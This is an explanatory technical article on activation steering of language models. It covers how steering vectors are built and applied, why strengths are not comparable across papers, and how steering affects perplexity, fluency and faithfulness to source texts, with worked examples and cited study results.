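# Activation steering of language models and its effects on perplexity and faithfulness to source text

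## What activation steering is and what it can cost

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. At a chosen point in the computation, a few lines of code add a fixed list of numbers to the activations. This can make a film review favourable, for example, or make a story keep returning to weddings. Many papers call the same approach activation engineering or representation engineering.

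Activation steering takes few resources to try, and it lets the user choose how strongly the output shows a property. However, strong steering tends to make the text less fluent, and when the model is working from a document, as in summarising or translating, the output can depart from the document's content.

### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33, and less likely words share the remainder. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again, repeating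 the process for longer outputs. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A base model only predicts the next token in this way. Developers usually train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses to produce an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests.

Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer then adjusts that list. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. It has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

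A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result back:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feedforward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the token's residual stream. In a summarising task, the source text influences the summary through attention. The feedforward part of the layer works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer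 on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

Steering relies on this design. Anything added to the residual stream at a middle layer stays there unless a later layer removes it, so it can affect every later layer and the final probabilities.

### Adding a vector

The simplest form of steering is activation addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation of one token at the chosen layer. The steering vector v is a list of the same length that represents a direction in the space of possible activations. The steering strength α is a single number that multiplies v, and h' is what the next layer receives in place of h. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = 2, then h' = (3.2, −1, 2.1). A negative α pushes the activation the opposite way, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

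In one experiment in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the researchers took a vector v from layer 40, around the middle of their model, and scaled it to length one. They added αv at every token position while the model generated its answer. The model always chose the most probable token instead of sampling at random, so any difference between two outputs came from α alone. The run with α = 0 was the control.

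The vector is usually the difference between a model's activations on contrasting inputs. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on "Hate" from its activations on "Love" and used the difference to make continuations more affectionate.

It is a little surprising that steering works, because in most programs, as Turner and colleagues point out, adding values to a roughly chosen place in memory would produce nonsense. The usual explanation is that language models represent many properties as directions. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have found such directions. If positive sentiment corresponds to roughly the same direction in many contexts, then moving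 any activation that way should make the next words more positive. The success of steering is evidence for this explanation, but the explanation fits only loosely, because the same vector can have different effects. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the change in the output depends on the activation to which the vector is added and on what the remaining layers compute from the sum.

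Values of α are not comparable across papers, so a strength of 2 may have a mild effect in one experiment and ruin the output in another. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the vector has length one, so α is the distance the activation moves. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately keeps its vectors at whatever length the subtraction produced, so the same α moves the activation further when the vector is longer. Turner and colleagues write the strength as c and typically keep its magnitude below 15, while a study of summaries discussed below writes it as λ and goes no further than 5.

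### Where the method came from

Earlier work on image generators showed that adding a suitable vector inside a network could change the image, for instance by putting a smile on a face. For language models, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, to find vectors that made the smallest GPT-2 reproduce a given sentence almost perfectly. They called these steering vectors, and found that arithmetic on them could turn a positive restaurant review into a negative one. In 2023, Turner and colleagues replaced the search with subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a broader programme of reading a concept such as honesty from a model's activations and controlling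 it by changing them. Their methods of control included adding a vector and removing a direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of prompt pairs instead of using one, which reduces the noise in the vector, and applied the method to instruction-tuned chat models. Many newer methods refine this approach. Some, according to the survey in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), change an activation's direction while preserving its magnitude.

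### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Activation steering changes a model's output by acting directly on its activations, without changing the prompt or the weights. Most people who want different text from a model change the prompt, which also alters the activations, as Jurafsky and Martin note, but only through the words the model receives. Fine-tuning, the other common option, trains the model further, which changes its weights.

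Steering allows finer control than prompting because α can take any value, while a word is either in the prompt or not. A steering vector also takes up none of the model's context window. Steering takes less computation than fine-tuning, although the saving is modest for small models. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, and less than five minutes on one processor to compute a steering vector. However, steering requires access to the model's internal activations. Companies that offer a model only through a programming interface generally do not provide this, so in practice steering is mostly a technique for people who run the model themselves. Steering can also be combined with prompting and fine-tuning.

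### Perplexity and fluency

Fluency is how natural and well formed a text reads, whether or not it is true or on topic. Human readers can judge it, but they are slow, so researchers often compute perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) )

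N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a text has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, which average −1.040. The perplexity is the exponential of 1.040, or about 2.83. This means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it had faced 2.83 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, when every token has probability 1. A single unlikely token can raise perplexity considerably. If the last probability falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the perplexity rises from 2.83 to 6.32.

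The model that computes the perplexity can be different from the one that wrote the text. Turner and colleagues, for example, scored their steered outputs with a separate OpenAI model. A perplexity therefore means little unless the scoring model is named. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page in the documentation of a widely used software library, says that the way a model splits text into tokens also directly affects the result. The page gives two perplexities for the same model on the same text, 19.44 and 16.44. The calculation splits a long text into chunks, and the lower figure comes from overlapping them, which gives the model more context for each prediction.

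Low perplexity does not guarantee fluency either, since a text that repeats itself can be very predictable.

### Faithfulness to a source text

Many writing tasks, such as summarising a report, rewriting a letter or translating a sentence, start from a source text. Faithfulness is the degree to which the output keeps the source text's meaning and adds nothing the source doesn't support.

A model might summarise the sentence "The council rejected the bridge plan on Tuesday by seven votes to four" as "On Tuesday the council approved the plan for a new bridge." This summary is fluent, and its perplexity would probably be low because councils often approve plans, but it reverses the council's decision. A reader could recover the facts from "Council bridge plan reject, Tuesday, seven four", but it is badly written.

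A statement can be true and still be unfaithful to the source. If the summary added the correct cost of the bridge, the addition would be unfaithful because nothing in the source supports it. Checking faithfulness therefore always requires comparing the summary with the source. Perplexity computed from the summary alone cannot be used to detect that "approved" should have been "rejected".

### The two costs

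Loss of fluency is the older finding. Subramani and colleagues saw it in 2022, when they steered the sentence "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment and got "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter". Panickssery and colleagues limited the steering strengths they used because both human readers and GPT-4, used as an LLM judge (a language model that scores another's output), found that larger ones degraded the text. Turner and colleagues measured the effect in a later revision of their paper. When they steered Llama 3, a model from Meta, to continue negative film reviews positively, the share of positive continuations rose from 42% to 67%, and perplexity rose from 6.1 to 15.2. When they steered the same model to make its output less toxic, neither toxicity nor perplexity changed much, with perplexity rising from 6.3 to 6.7.

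Newer methods have not removed the trade-off. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. They measured side effects (unintended changes) in areas including fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. Stronger steering generally increased both the intended effect and the side effects. Some steering methods made the models express the target concept more strongly than the better of two prompting methods did, but all of these caused more side effects overall. Both Gemma models are small and date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones. None of the measures compares generated text with a source document.

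Loss of faithfulness has been studied less. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models as they summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. One article was about Finnair's flights over Ukraine after the loss of Flight MH17. Without steering, the model wrote that the airline had been criticised on social media. At a steering strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The phrase is ordinary English, and a reader who hadn't seen the article would have no reason to doubt it.

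Braun and colleagues found that as steering strength rises, models tend to invent facts that suit the steering direction first, and start repeating the same words only at still higher strengths. A steered summary can therefore read well but be unfaithful to its source. Someone who raises the strength until the prose breaks down, then lowers it slightly, may choose a setting at which the model is already making things up.

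## Building a steering vector and adding it to the model

Most steering vectors are a difference of means: a model's average activation on examples that have a property, minus its average activation on examples that lack it. Building one requires no training. The procedure is:

1. Choose contrasting examples, such as formal and casual versions of the same request.
2. Run the model on every example and record the activation at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over several.
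3. Average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other.
4. Choose a layer and a set of tokens. While the model generates text, multiply the vector by the steering strength α and add it there.

For properties with no clear opposite, a common substitute is to subtract the average activation over the whole dataset, including the examples with the property (*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, 2025).

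### A worked example

Suppose someone wants a model to write more formal letters, and the model's activations have only three numbers. They write two pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair ask the same question, one with the instruction "Answer formally" and the other with "Answer casually". At the last token of each prompt, they record these activations:

| | Formal | Casual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
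| Pair 1 | (4, 0, 2) | (1, −1, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 3) |
| Average | (3, 1.5, 3) | (1, 0.5, 1) | (2, 1, 2) |

The steering vector is v = (2, 1, 2). If the model later produces the activation h = (1, 1, 0) and α is 0.5, the next layer receives (1, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 1, 2) = (2, 1.5, 1).

The shift from casual to formal differs between the two pairs, so v is a compromise. If d is the difference for a pair, adding v to the casual activation misses the formal one by d − v. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the average squared length of these misses is smallest when v is the average of the differences. In the example, this minimum is 2. Using the difference from pair 1 alone would fit that pair perfectly but raise the average to 4. The theorem only covers activations, so a vector that is optimal in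 this sense may still steer weakly or damage the text.

A useful early check is how well the pairs agree, meaning how closely their differences point in the same direction. This can be measured with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two that are perpendicular. In the example, both differences have a cosine similarity of 0.90 with v. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pairs agreed more. The size of the differences is less informative. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the gap separating the two groups and how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour.

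### One pair of prompts or many

Turner and colleagues built each vector from a single pair of prompts. They padded the shorter prompt with spaces until both had the same number of tokens, ran the model on both, and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, token by token. They then added the result to the activations at the start of the user's prompt.

The second prompt in the pair matters. When the steering vector contrasted "Love" with a blank instead of "Hate", GPT-2 XL still continued "I hate you because" with insults. The activation for "Love" presumably reflects much that has nothing to do with affection, such as the fact that it is a single short word, and subtracting the activation for a similar prompt like "Hate" removes most of this.

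A good pair takes minutes to find, which makes this approach convenient for exploring, but it is less dependable. When Turner and colleagues repeated their examples on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, the pairs for anger, for harm and for moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome no longer worked. Any quirk of the two prompts also ends up in the vector.

Panickssery and colleagues built each vector from between 290 and 1,000 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The prompts differ only in that one token, where the researchers recorded the activations. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels almost everything the prompts share, but not the difference between the letters "A" and "B". If "A" showed the behaviour in every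 question, the vector would partly represent the letter "A". Varying which letter shows the behaviour averages this out.

It is not clear how many pairs are enough. Zou and colleagues report that 5 to 128 examples are typically effective for their method. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) used 16 prompts for each target in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. A few dozen varied pairs seem a reasonable start, with more if the activation differences are inconsistent from pair to pair.

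### What badly matched pairs put into the vector

Using many pairs removes accidental differences between the two groups but not systematic ones, because anything that differs on average ends up in the vector. Suppose the formal examples are also longer than the casual ones, and the third number in the worked example tracks length. The final 2 in v = (2, 1, 2) then pushes the model towards longer text, and adding more pairs with the same flaw will not remove it. Differences in format and topic can enter the vector in the same way.

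Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by deliberately skewing the topics in the training data. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built vectors from two training sets of equal size. One set had a natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single group of related topics. Each vector was the average activation for one concept minus the average across all concepts.

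With the skewed set, a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency (maximum 2) fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so it pointed mostly at the topic. When the researchers removed that direction from the vector, the score recovered to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

The obvious remedy is for the two texts in each pair to differ only in the target property, with the same question, format and length. This is harder with existing texts that were not written as pairs. For these, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches individual tokens. It pairs each activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from a batch of negative texts, then subtracts one from the other.

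Matching the topics of the contrasting texts matters particularly when the model works from a source text. A cheerfulness vector built from cheerful holiday reviews and gloomy financial reports could push a summary of any source towards beaches and hotels as well as cheerfulness.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the prompts for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, so even careful matching does not produce a single correct vector.

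### Which text and which token to record

The last token's activation is a good one to record, and many researchers do so. It is the only activation that can reflect the whole example, because attention never draws on later tokens. The model also uses it to predict what comes next.

An average of the activations over all the tokens depends less on any single token, and it may suit properties that run through the whole text. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) built vectors that shift a model from one language towards another, and found that averaging worked consistently better than using the last token.

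Recording at a fixed position can also capture the activation of the wrong token. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), the fixed position often fell on padding, the filler tokens that make texts equally long, or on the end-of-text token. The researchers instead located the closing bracket after the answer letter and recorded the activation there.

Another choice is whether the examples should contain a prompt, an answer or both. Ye and colleagues compared these options while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. They steered three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets: eleven everyday things such as coffee or cats, seven tones and styles, refusing to answer, and talking nonsense. For emoji-heavy writing, a prompt-only example contained a question and an instruction to use emoji, while an answer-only example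 contained just a reply full of emoji.

The steered models then answered general questions that did not mention the target. An output counted as a success only if an LLM judge found that it both showed the target and was readable. The table gives the success rates, averaged over several ways of turning activations into a vector:

| Text in the examples | Activation recorded | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
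|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | Average | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Average | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Examples that contained only the answer produced the worst steering vectors, although they show the target most plainly. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the difference between what a model is about to write and what it has already written. The activation at the end of a prompt that asks for emoji must prepare an emoji-heavy reply, while the activation at the end of the reply no longer has to.

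Tests of this explanation used tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors from activations recorded just before the model answered "small" to "big" steered it far better than vectors averaged over text that already included "small". Averaging over a prompt and a long answer can still work, probably because a model that has begun writing in a style keeps preparing to continue in it.

The best prompts in the study combined an instruction, three demonstrations and an answer cut off just before the target. With the last token, their success rates were 0.389 on Llama, 0.640 on Qwen and 0.625 on Gemma.

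The choice of what to subtract mattered at least as much. On Gemma, with prompt-only examples and the last token, averaging the positive examples without subtracting anything gave a success rate of 0.206, while the difference of means gave 0.767. The researchers did better still by subtracting the activation for the same final question and unfinished answer, without the instruction and demonstrations. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised the success rate of the difference of means from 0.601 to 0.863 on Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen.

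The evidence against answer-only examples is strong. When Ye and colleagues chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and measured success on another, prompt-only examples with the last token still outperformed answer-only examples by 0.198 to 0.287.

Prompt-only examples have a less secure lead over averaging across prompt and answer. The lead disappears on Qwen, and on Gemma it comes from methods of building a vector other than the difference of means. With the difference of means, averaging over prompt and answer scored 0.786, slightly higher than the 0.767 for prompt-only examples.

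The absolute success rates also depend heavily on the judge. With a different judge, the rate for averaged answer-only examples on Llama rose from 0.119 to 0.589. None of the tasks involved a source document, so the study did not test which choice best preserves faithfulness.

### Other ways to find a direction

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the common methods and adopts the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported. This method has four main alternatives.

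**Principal components.** Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Zou and colleagues apply it to the differences between paired activations. When they look for a behaviour such as honesty, they first flip the sign of every other difference, because otherwise the analysis can miss what the pairs have in common. In the worked example, the differences (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) vary only along (1, 0, −1), which is perpendicular to v. Flipping the second difference gives (−1, −1, −3), and the line between this point and (3, 1, 1) is parallel to v.

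Im and Li, whose version has no flip, got poor results. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering with the principal component gave 64% accuracy, against 90% for the difference of means. Ye and colleagues, however, found principal components slightly better on Gemma, at 0.827 against 0.767 for prompt-only examples with the last token. The method also does not determine which end of the direction is positive, so the user has to check this against labelled examples.

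**Classifier weights.** A linear classifier multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict whether the property is present. The weights form a vector, and moving an activation along it raises the classifier's score for the property. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) finds its direction this way, using activations averaged over each response. Im and Li point out that with few examples, training can pull the weights away from the difference of means. Zou and colleagues caution more generally that a direction that detects a property well does not necessarily control it well.

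**Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of them active at once. Each feature has a vector that can be used for steering. Ye and colleagues ran their examples through an autoencoder, picked out the features that were active across the whole batch, and tried each one. The method requires an existing autoencoder for the model. The researchers found no suitable one for Qwen2.5 7B, so they left that model out of this comparison. On Gemma, the best features scored 0.702, compared with 0.767 for the difference of means in the same setting.

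One can also train the vector by gradient descent instead of calculating it from recorded activations. The user chooses a target text, measures how probable the steered model makes it, and repeatedly adjusts the vector to raise that probability while keeping the model's weights fixed. Subramani and colleagues found their vectors this way. Unlike the difference of means, training optimizes the output directly, but it takes more computation and memory, and every new vector needs its own training run.

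### Where to add the vector

Steering vectors usually work best when added at the middle layers. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effect at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. A vector built from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, in some cases better at earlier ones, but its effect fell steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model may already have used the relevant information. The best layer can depend on the property being steered. In GPT-2 XL, Turner and colleagues had most success with a "Love" vector at layer 6 and a more abstract conspiracy vector at layer 23.

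The choice of tokens varies more. Turner and colleagues steered the first few tokens of the prompt. Steering later tokens had a stronger effect, but steering the last one reliably broke the syntax. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the prompt.

For a summary or translation, the prompt contains the source text. If steering starts after the prompt, the model processes the source normally, and steering affects only how it generates the output. If steering also covers the prompt, it alters the activations for the source, which the model then uses to generate every later token.

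The same vector can also remove a property. Zou and colleagues do this by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along v:

h' = h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

The dot product h · v multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For h = (1, 1, 0) and v = (2, 1, 2), h · v is 3 and v · v is 9. The formula therefore subtracts a third of v from h, which leaves (0.33, 0.67, −0.67). This version has no strength setting unless the user adds one.

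### Why strengths from different papers are not comparable

The vector in the worked example has a length of 3, so α = 0.5 moves the activation by 1.5. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) first scales the vector to length one, and with that scaling the same shift would need α = 1.5.

Other papers tie the scale to the activations. Xenos and colleagues set the strength as a proportion of each token's own activation length. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* scales the vector so that α = 1 covers the average gap between the two groups of examples. The same setting of α = 1 therefore has four different meanings:

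| Scale of the vector | Distance moved at α = 1 | In the worked example | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged difference | Length of the difference | 3 | Turner and colleagues |
| Length one | 1 | 1 | *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* |
| Proportion of the activation | Length of h | 1.41 | Xenos and colleagues |
| Gap between the groups | Average gap along the direction | 3, if the direction is that of v | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* |

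Panickssery and colleagues note that activations generally grow longer from one layer to the next, so adding a vector of length one changes them proportionally less late in the model than early on.

The distance moved divided by the length of the original activation is a more informative figure. Turner and colleagues calculated this ratio for their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector. At a strength of 10, the vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. However, they added it at only a few tokens, and the same ratio at every generated token would presumably do much more damage.

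Moving activations the same distance can also have different effects, depending on the direction. When Turner and colleagues added a random vector as long as the anger vector, at a strength of 1, the text showed little visible change.

Differences in vector length can also distort comparisons between methods or datasets. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that examples with larger gaps between right and wrong answers produced vectors with stronger effects, but much of this advantage disappeared once the vectors had the same length. A fair comparison therefore has to scale the vectors to the same length or find the best strength for each one separately.

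## Measuring fluency: what perplexity shows and misses

Researchers who steer a model often report a perplexity as evidence that the text is still fluent. They use the word for three different measurements, which differ in the model that does the scoring and the text it scores:

| Scoring model | Text scored | What a rise can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steered model | Fixed text written by people | The model has become worse at predicting ordinary language | Faults that appear only when the model generates text |
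| A separate model | The steered output | The output is unusual by an independent standard | Repetition, because it is predictable |
| The same model without steering | The steered output | The output has moved away from what the model normally writes | Repetition, and whether the move was the intended one |

When perplexity is measured on human-written text, the model predicts each token from the words the person wrote, so a bad prediction doesn't affect the next one. A model generating text continues from its own output, so one odd choice can lead to worse ones. A steered model can therefore have low perplexity on human text and still get stuck repeating itself when it generates.

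The other two measurements score the text a user would read, but the intended change in the text also affects them. When Turner and colleagues steered a model to continue negative film reviews positively, a separate model computed the perplexity of each continuation given the start of the review. Praise is unexpected after a hostile opening, even if it is well written, so the researchers describe part of the rise in perplexity as unavoidable.

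The steered model's perplexity on its own output is a poor test of fluency. Steering raises the probability of the words the model then chooses, so even damaged text can have low perplexity.

### The wedding experiment

In 2023, Turner and colleagues measured the perplexity of a steered GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, on human-written text. They built a steering vector by subtracting the activations for a blank space from those for "weddings", then added it at layer 16 with a strength of 1.

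The test text came from 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The researchers split the documents into sentences and divided the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's. A ratio below 1 means steering improved the predictions. For comparison, they ran the unsteered model with "weddings" placed before each sentence.

| Sentences | Steering | Adding the word "weddings" |
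|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Not about weddings | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Steering lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences and left it almost unchanged on the rest. The extra word lowered perplexity nearly as much on the wedding sentences but raised it on the others. Steering increased the probability of the token "bride" the most, by a factor of about five on average.

The drop in perplexity on wedding sentences is evidence that the steering worked, but it says little about fluency. The ratio of 0.994 is more relevant, because it indicates that the model could still predict ordinary English. But this applies only to mild steering. With a different wedding vector at a strength of 100, the same model wrote "I don't know what i n the being of it". Turner and colleagues also steered only the positions at the start of each text, and left the predictions at those positions out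 of the calculation.

Even on fixed text, a model can have low perplexity and still make wrong predictions. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved this for a class of transformers in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. If such a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity. The proof does not show that such sequences are common.

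### When steering lowers perplexity

Steering can damage text without raising its perplexity much. In *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, Pletenev (2026) tested whether steering could serve as a hidden mark for identifying machine-written text, and also measured fluency. Pletenev steered two small models and used each one, unsteered, to score the results. The table gives the perplexity of text steered towards formality, divided by the perplexity of unsteered text. Steering strength is a proportion of each activation's length.

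| Strength | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 1.23 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 11.9 | Too damaged to score |

On Llama, perplexity rises steadily with steering strength, which gives a clear warning that fluency is declining. On Qwen, it falls at first, which Pletenev attributes to more generic phrasing. At a strength of 0.6, it is only 15% above normal, although one output in ten has collapsed into a loop such as "The singular and singularly singular singular". Scoring the same outputs with a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, did not solve the problem, as their perplexity was still only 1.13 times the normal level.

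The perplexity formula explains why loops score so well. Suppose a model writes an odd phrase of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.05. The phrase alone has a perplexity of 20. If the model repeats it four more times, the scoring model picks up the pattern and might give each repeated token a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of all 20 tokens is then 1.98. A fluent sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, has a perplexity of 5, so the loop scores better than the sentence.

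Pletenev therefore measures distortion as the absolute value of the ratio's logarithm, so a change in either direction counts. The bland text at strength 0.4 scores 0.33, but the partly collapsed text at 0.6 scores only 0.14, so detecting loops still requires a direct check for repetition.

### Perplexity against judged fluency

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested how closely perplexity tracks fluency across many models and methods. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3 3B and of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

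The goal was to make the models write about 60 concepts: ten categories, such as vegetables and sports, and five members of each. For each concept, each model wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens in response to general prompts such as "Tell a story".

The researchers compared three steering methods:

- **Contrastive activation addition** adds a difference of means, recorded at the last token of each example, to every new token.
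- **Inference-time intervention** takes its direction from a linear classifier and changes only the last token in the sequence at each step.
- **Linear AcT** rescales and shifts the activations so that their distribution on other text resembles their distribution on text about the concept.

They also tested prompting, light fine-tuning and the unmodified models. An LLM judge, OLMo 2 32B, scored the outputs from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the prompt. They computed perplexity with a smaller OLMo 2 model.

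In the base models, steering that introduced the concept also made the text considerably less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Much of the decline came from repetition. Of the three steering methods, contrastive activation addition best balanced concept and fluency. Prompting and fine-tuning did better on both, but all three steering methods did better on a separate task, removing toxic language.

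Macocco and colleagues averaged perplexity and judged fluency within each of 48 combinations of model and method, and found a rank correlation of 0 between the two measures. A rank correlation of 1 means that both measures put the combinations in the same order, −1 means that the orders are opposite, and 0 means that there is no overall tendency either way.

Some of the generated texts make the reason clear:

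| Generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A sentence about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The loop has the lowest perplexity because it is so predictable. The question about the carrot is grammatical but scores badly because it is unusual and too short to give the scoring model much context. Ornate writing also scores badly. A model fine-tuned to write about socks produced "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer" when asked to describe a sound. This is fluent, but few of its words are easy to predict.

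The correlation of 0 is strong evidence against using perplexity alone to rank different models or methods by fluency. Perplexity can still be a good warning of lost fluency when a single model is steered at increasing strengths, as it was for Pletenev's Llama model. Low perplexity can come from plain, fluent text or from repetitive text, and high perplexity from broken text or ornate prose, so these cases can cancel out in the correlation. The calculation also pools very different models. The instruction-tuned ones wrote shorter and more complex texts, which had higher perplexity but were also more fluent.

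### Measuring repetition and word variety

The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure than perplexity, tracked fluency better. It is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words, and its rank correlation with judged fluency was 0.81.

One steered model kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". This sentence has ten words, six of them distinct, so its ratio of distinct words to total words is 0.6. Writing it twice lowers the ratio to 0.3, and ten times to 0.06.

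The type-token ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words such as "the" recur, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length. The instruction-tuned models' shorter outputs may therefore account for part of the 0.81. A jumble such as "Tuesday bridge seven reject council" has a perfect ratio of 1, though its perplexity would probably be high. Macocco and colleagues warn that the measure may be too crude for future methods that damage text in subtler ways than making it loop.

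Counting repeated sequences of words is a more specific test for loops, since good writing often reuses single words but rarely repeats the same four words in a row. Pletenev rejects a steering strength if more than 5% of its outputs are either empty or repetitive, meaning that fewer than half of their four-word sequences are distinct. This rule caught the collapsed formal text on Qwen, but on Llama it rejected no strengths beyond those that a perplexity limit had already excluded.

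*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) requires repetition rates below 0.25 for single words, 0.3 for word pairs and 0.2 for four-word sequences.

Another option is to combine repetition and perplexity in one score. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) proposes:

fluency-diversity rate = D² / ln(perplexity)

D is the share of word pairs that are distinct. If each token in the 20-token loop from the earlier calculation is a word, only 4 of the loop's 19 pairs are distinct, so D is 0.21 and the score is about 0.06. The fluent sentence, with a perplexity of 5 and no repeated pairs, scores 0.62. The formula therefore ranks the two texts correctly, which perplexity alone did not. But it still penalises ornate writing, and a low score does not distinguish repetitive text from incoherent text.

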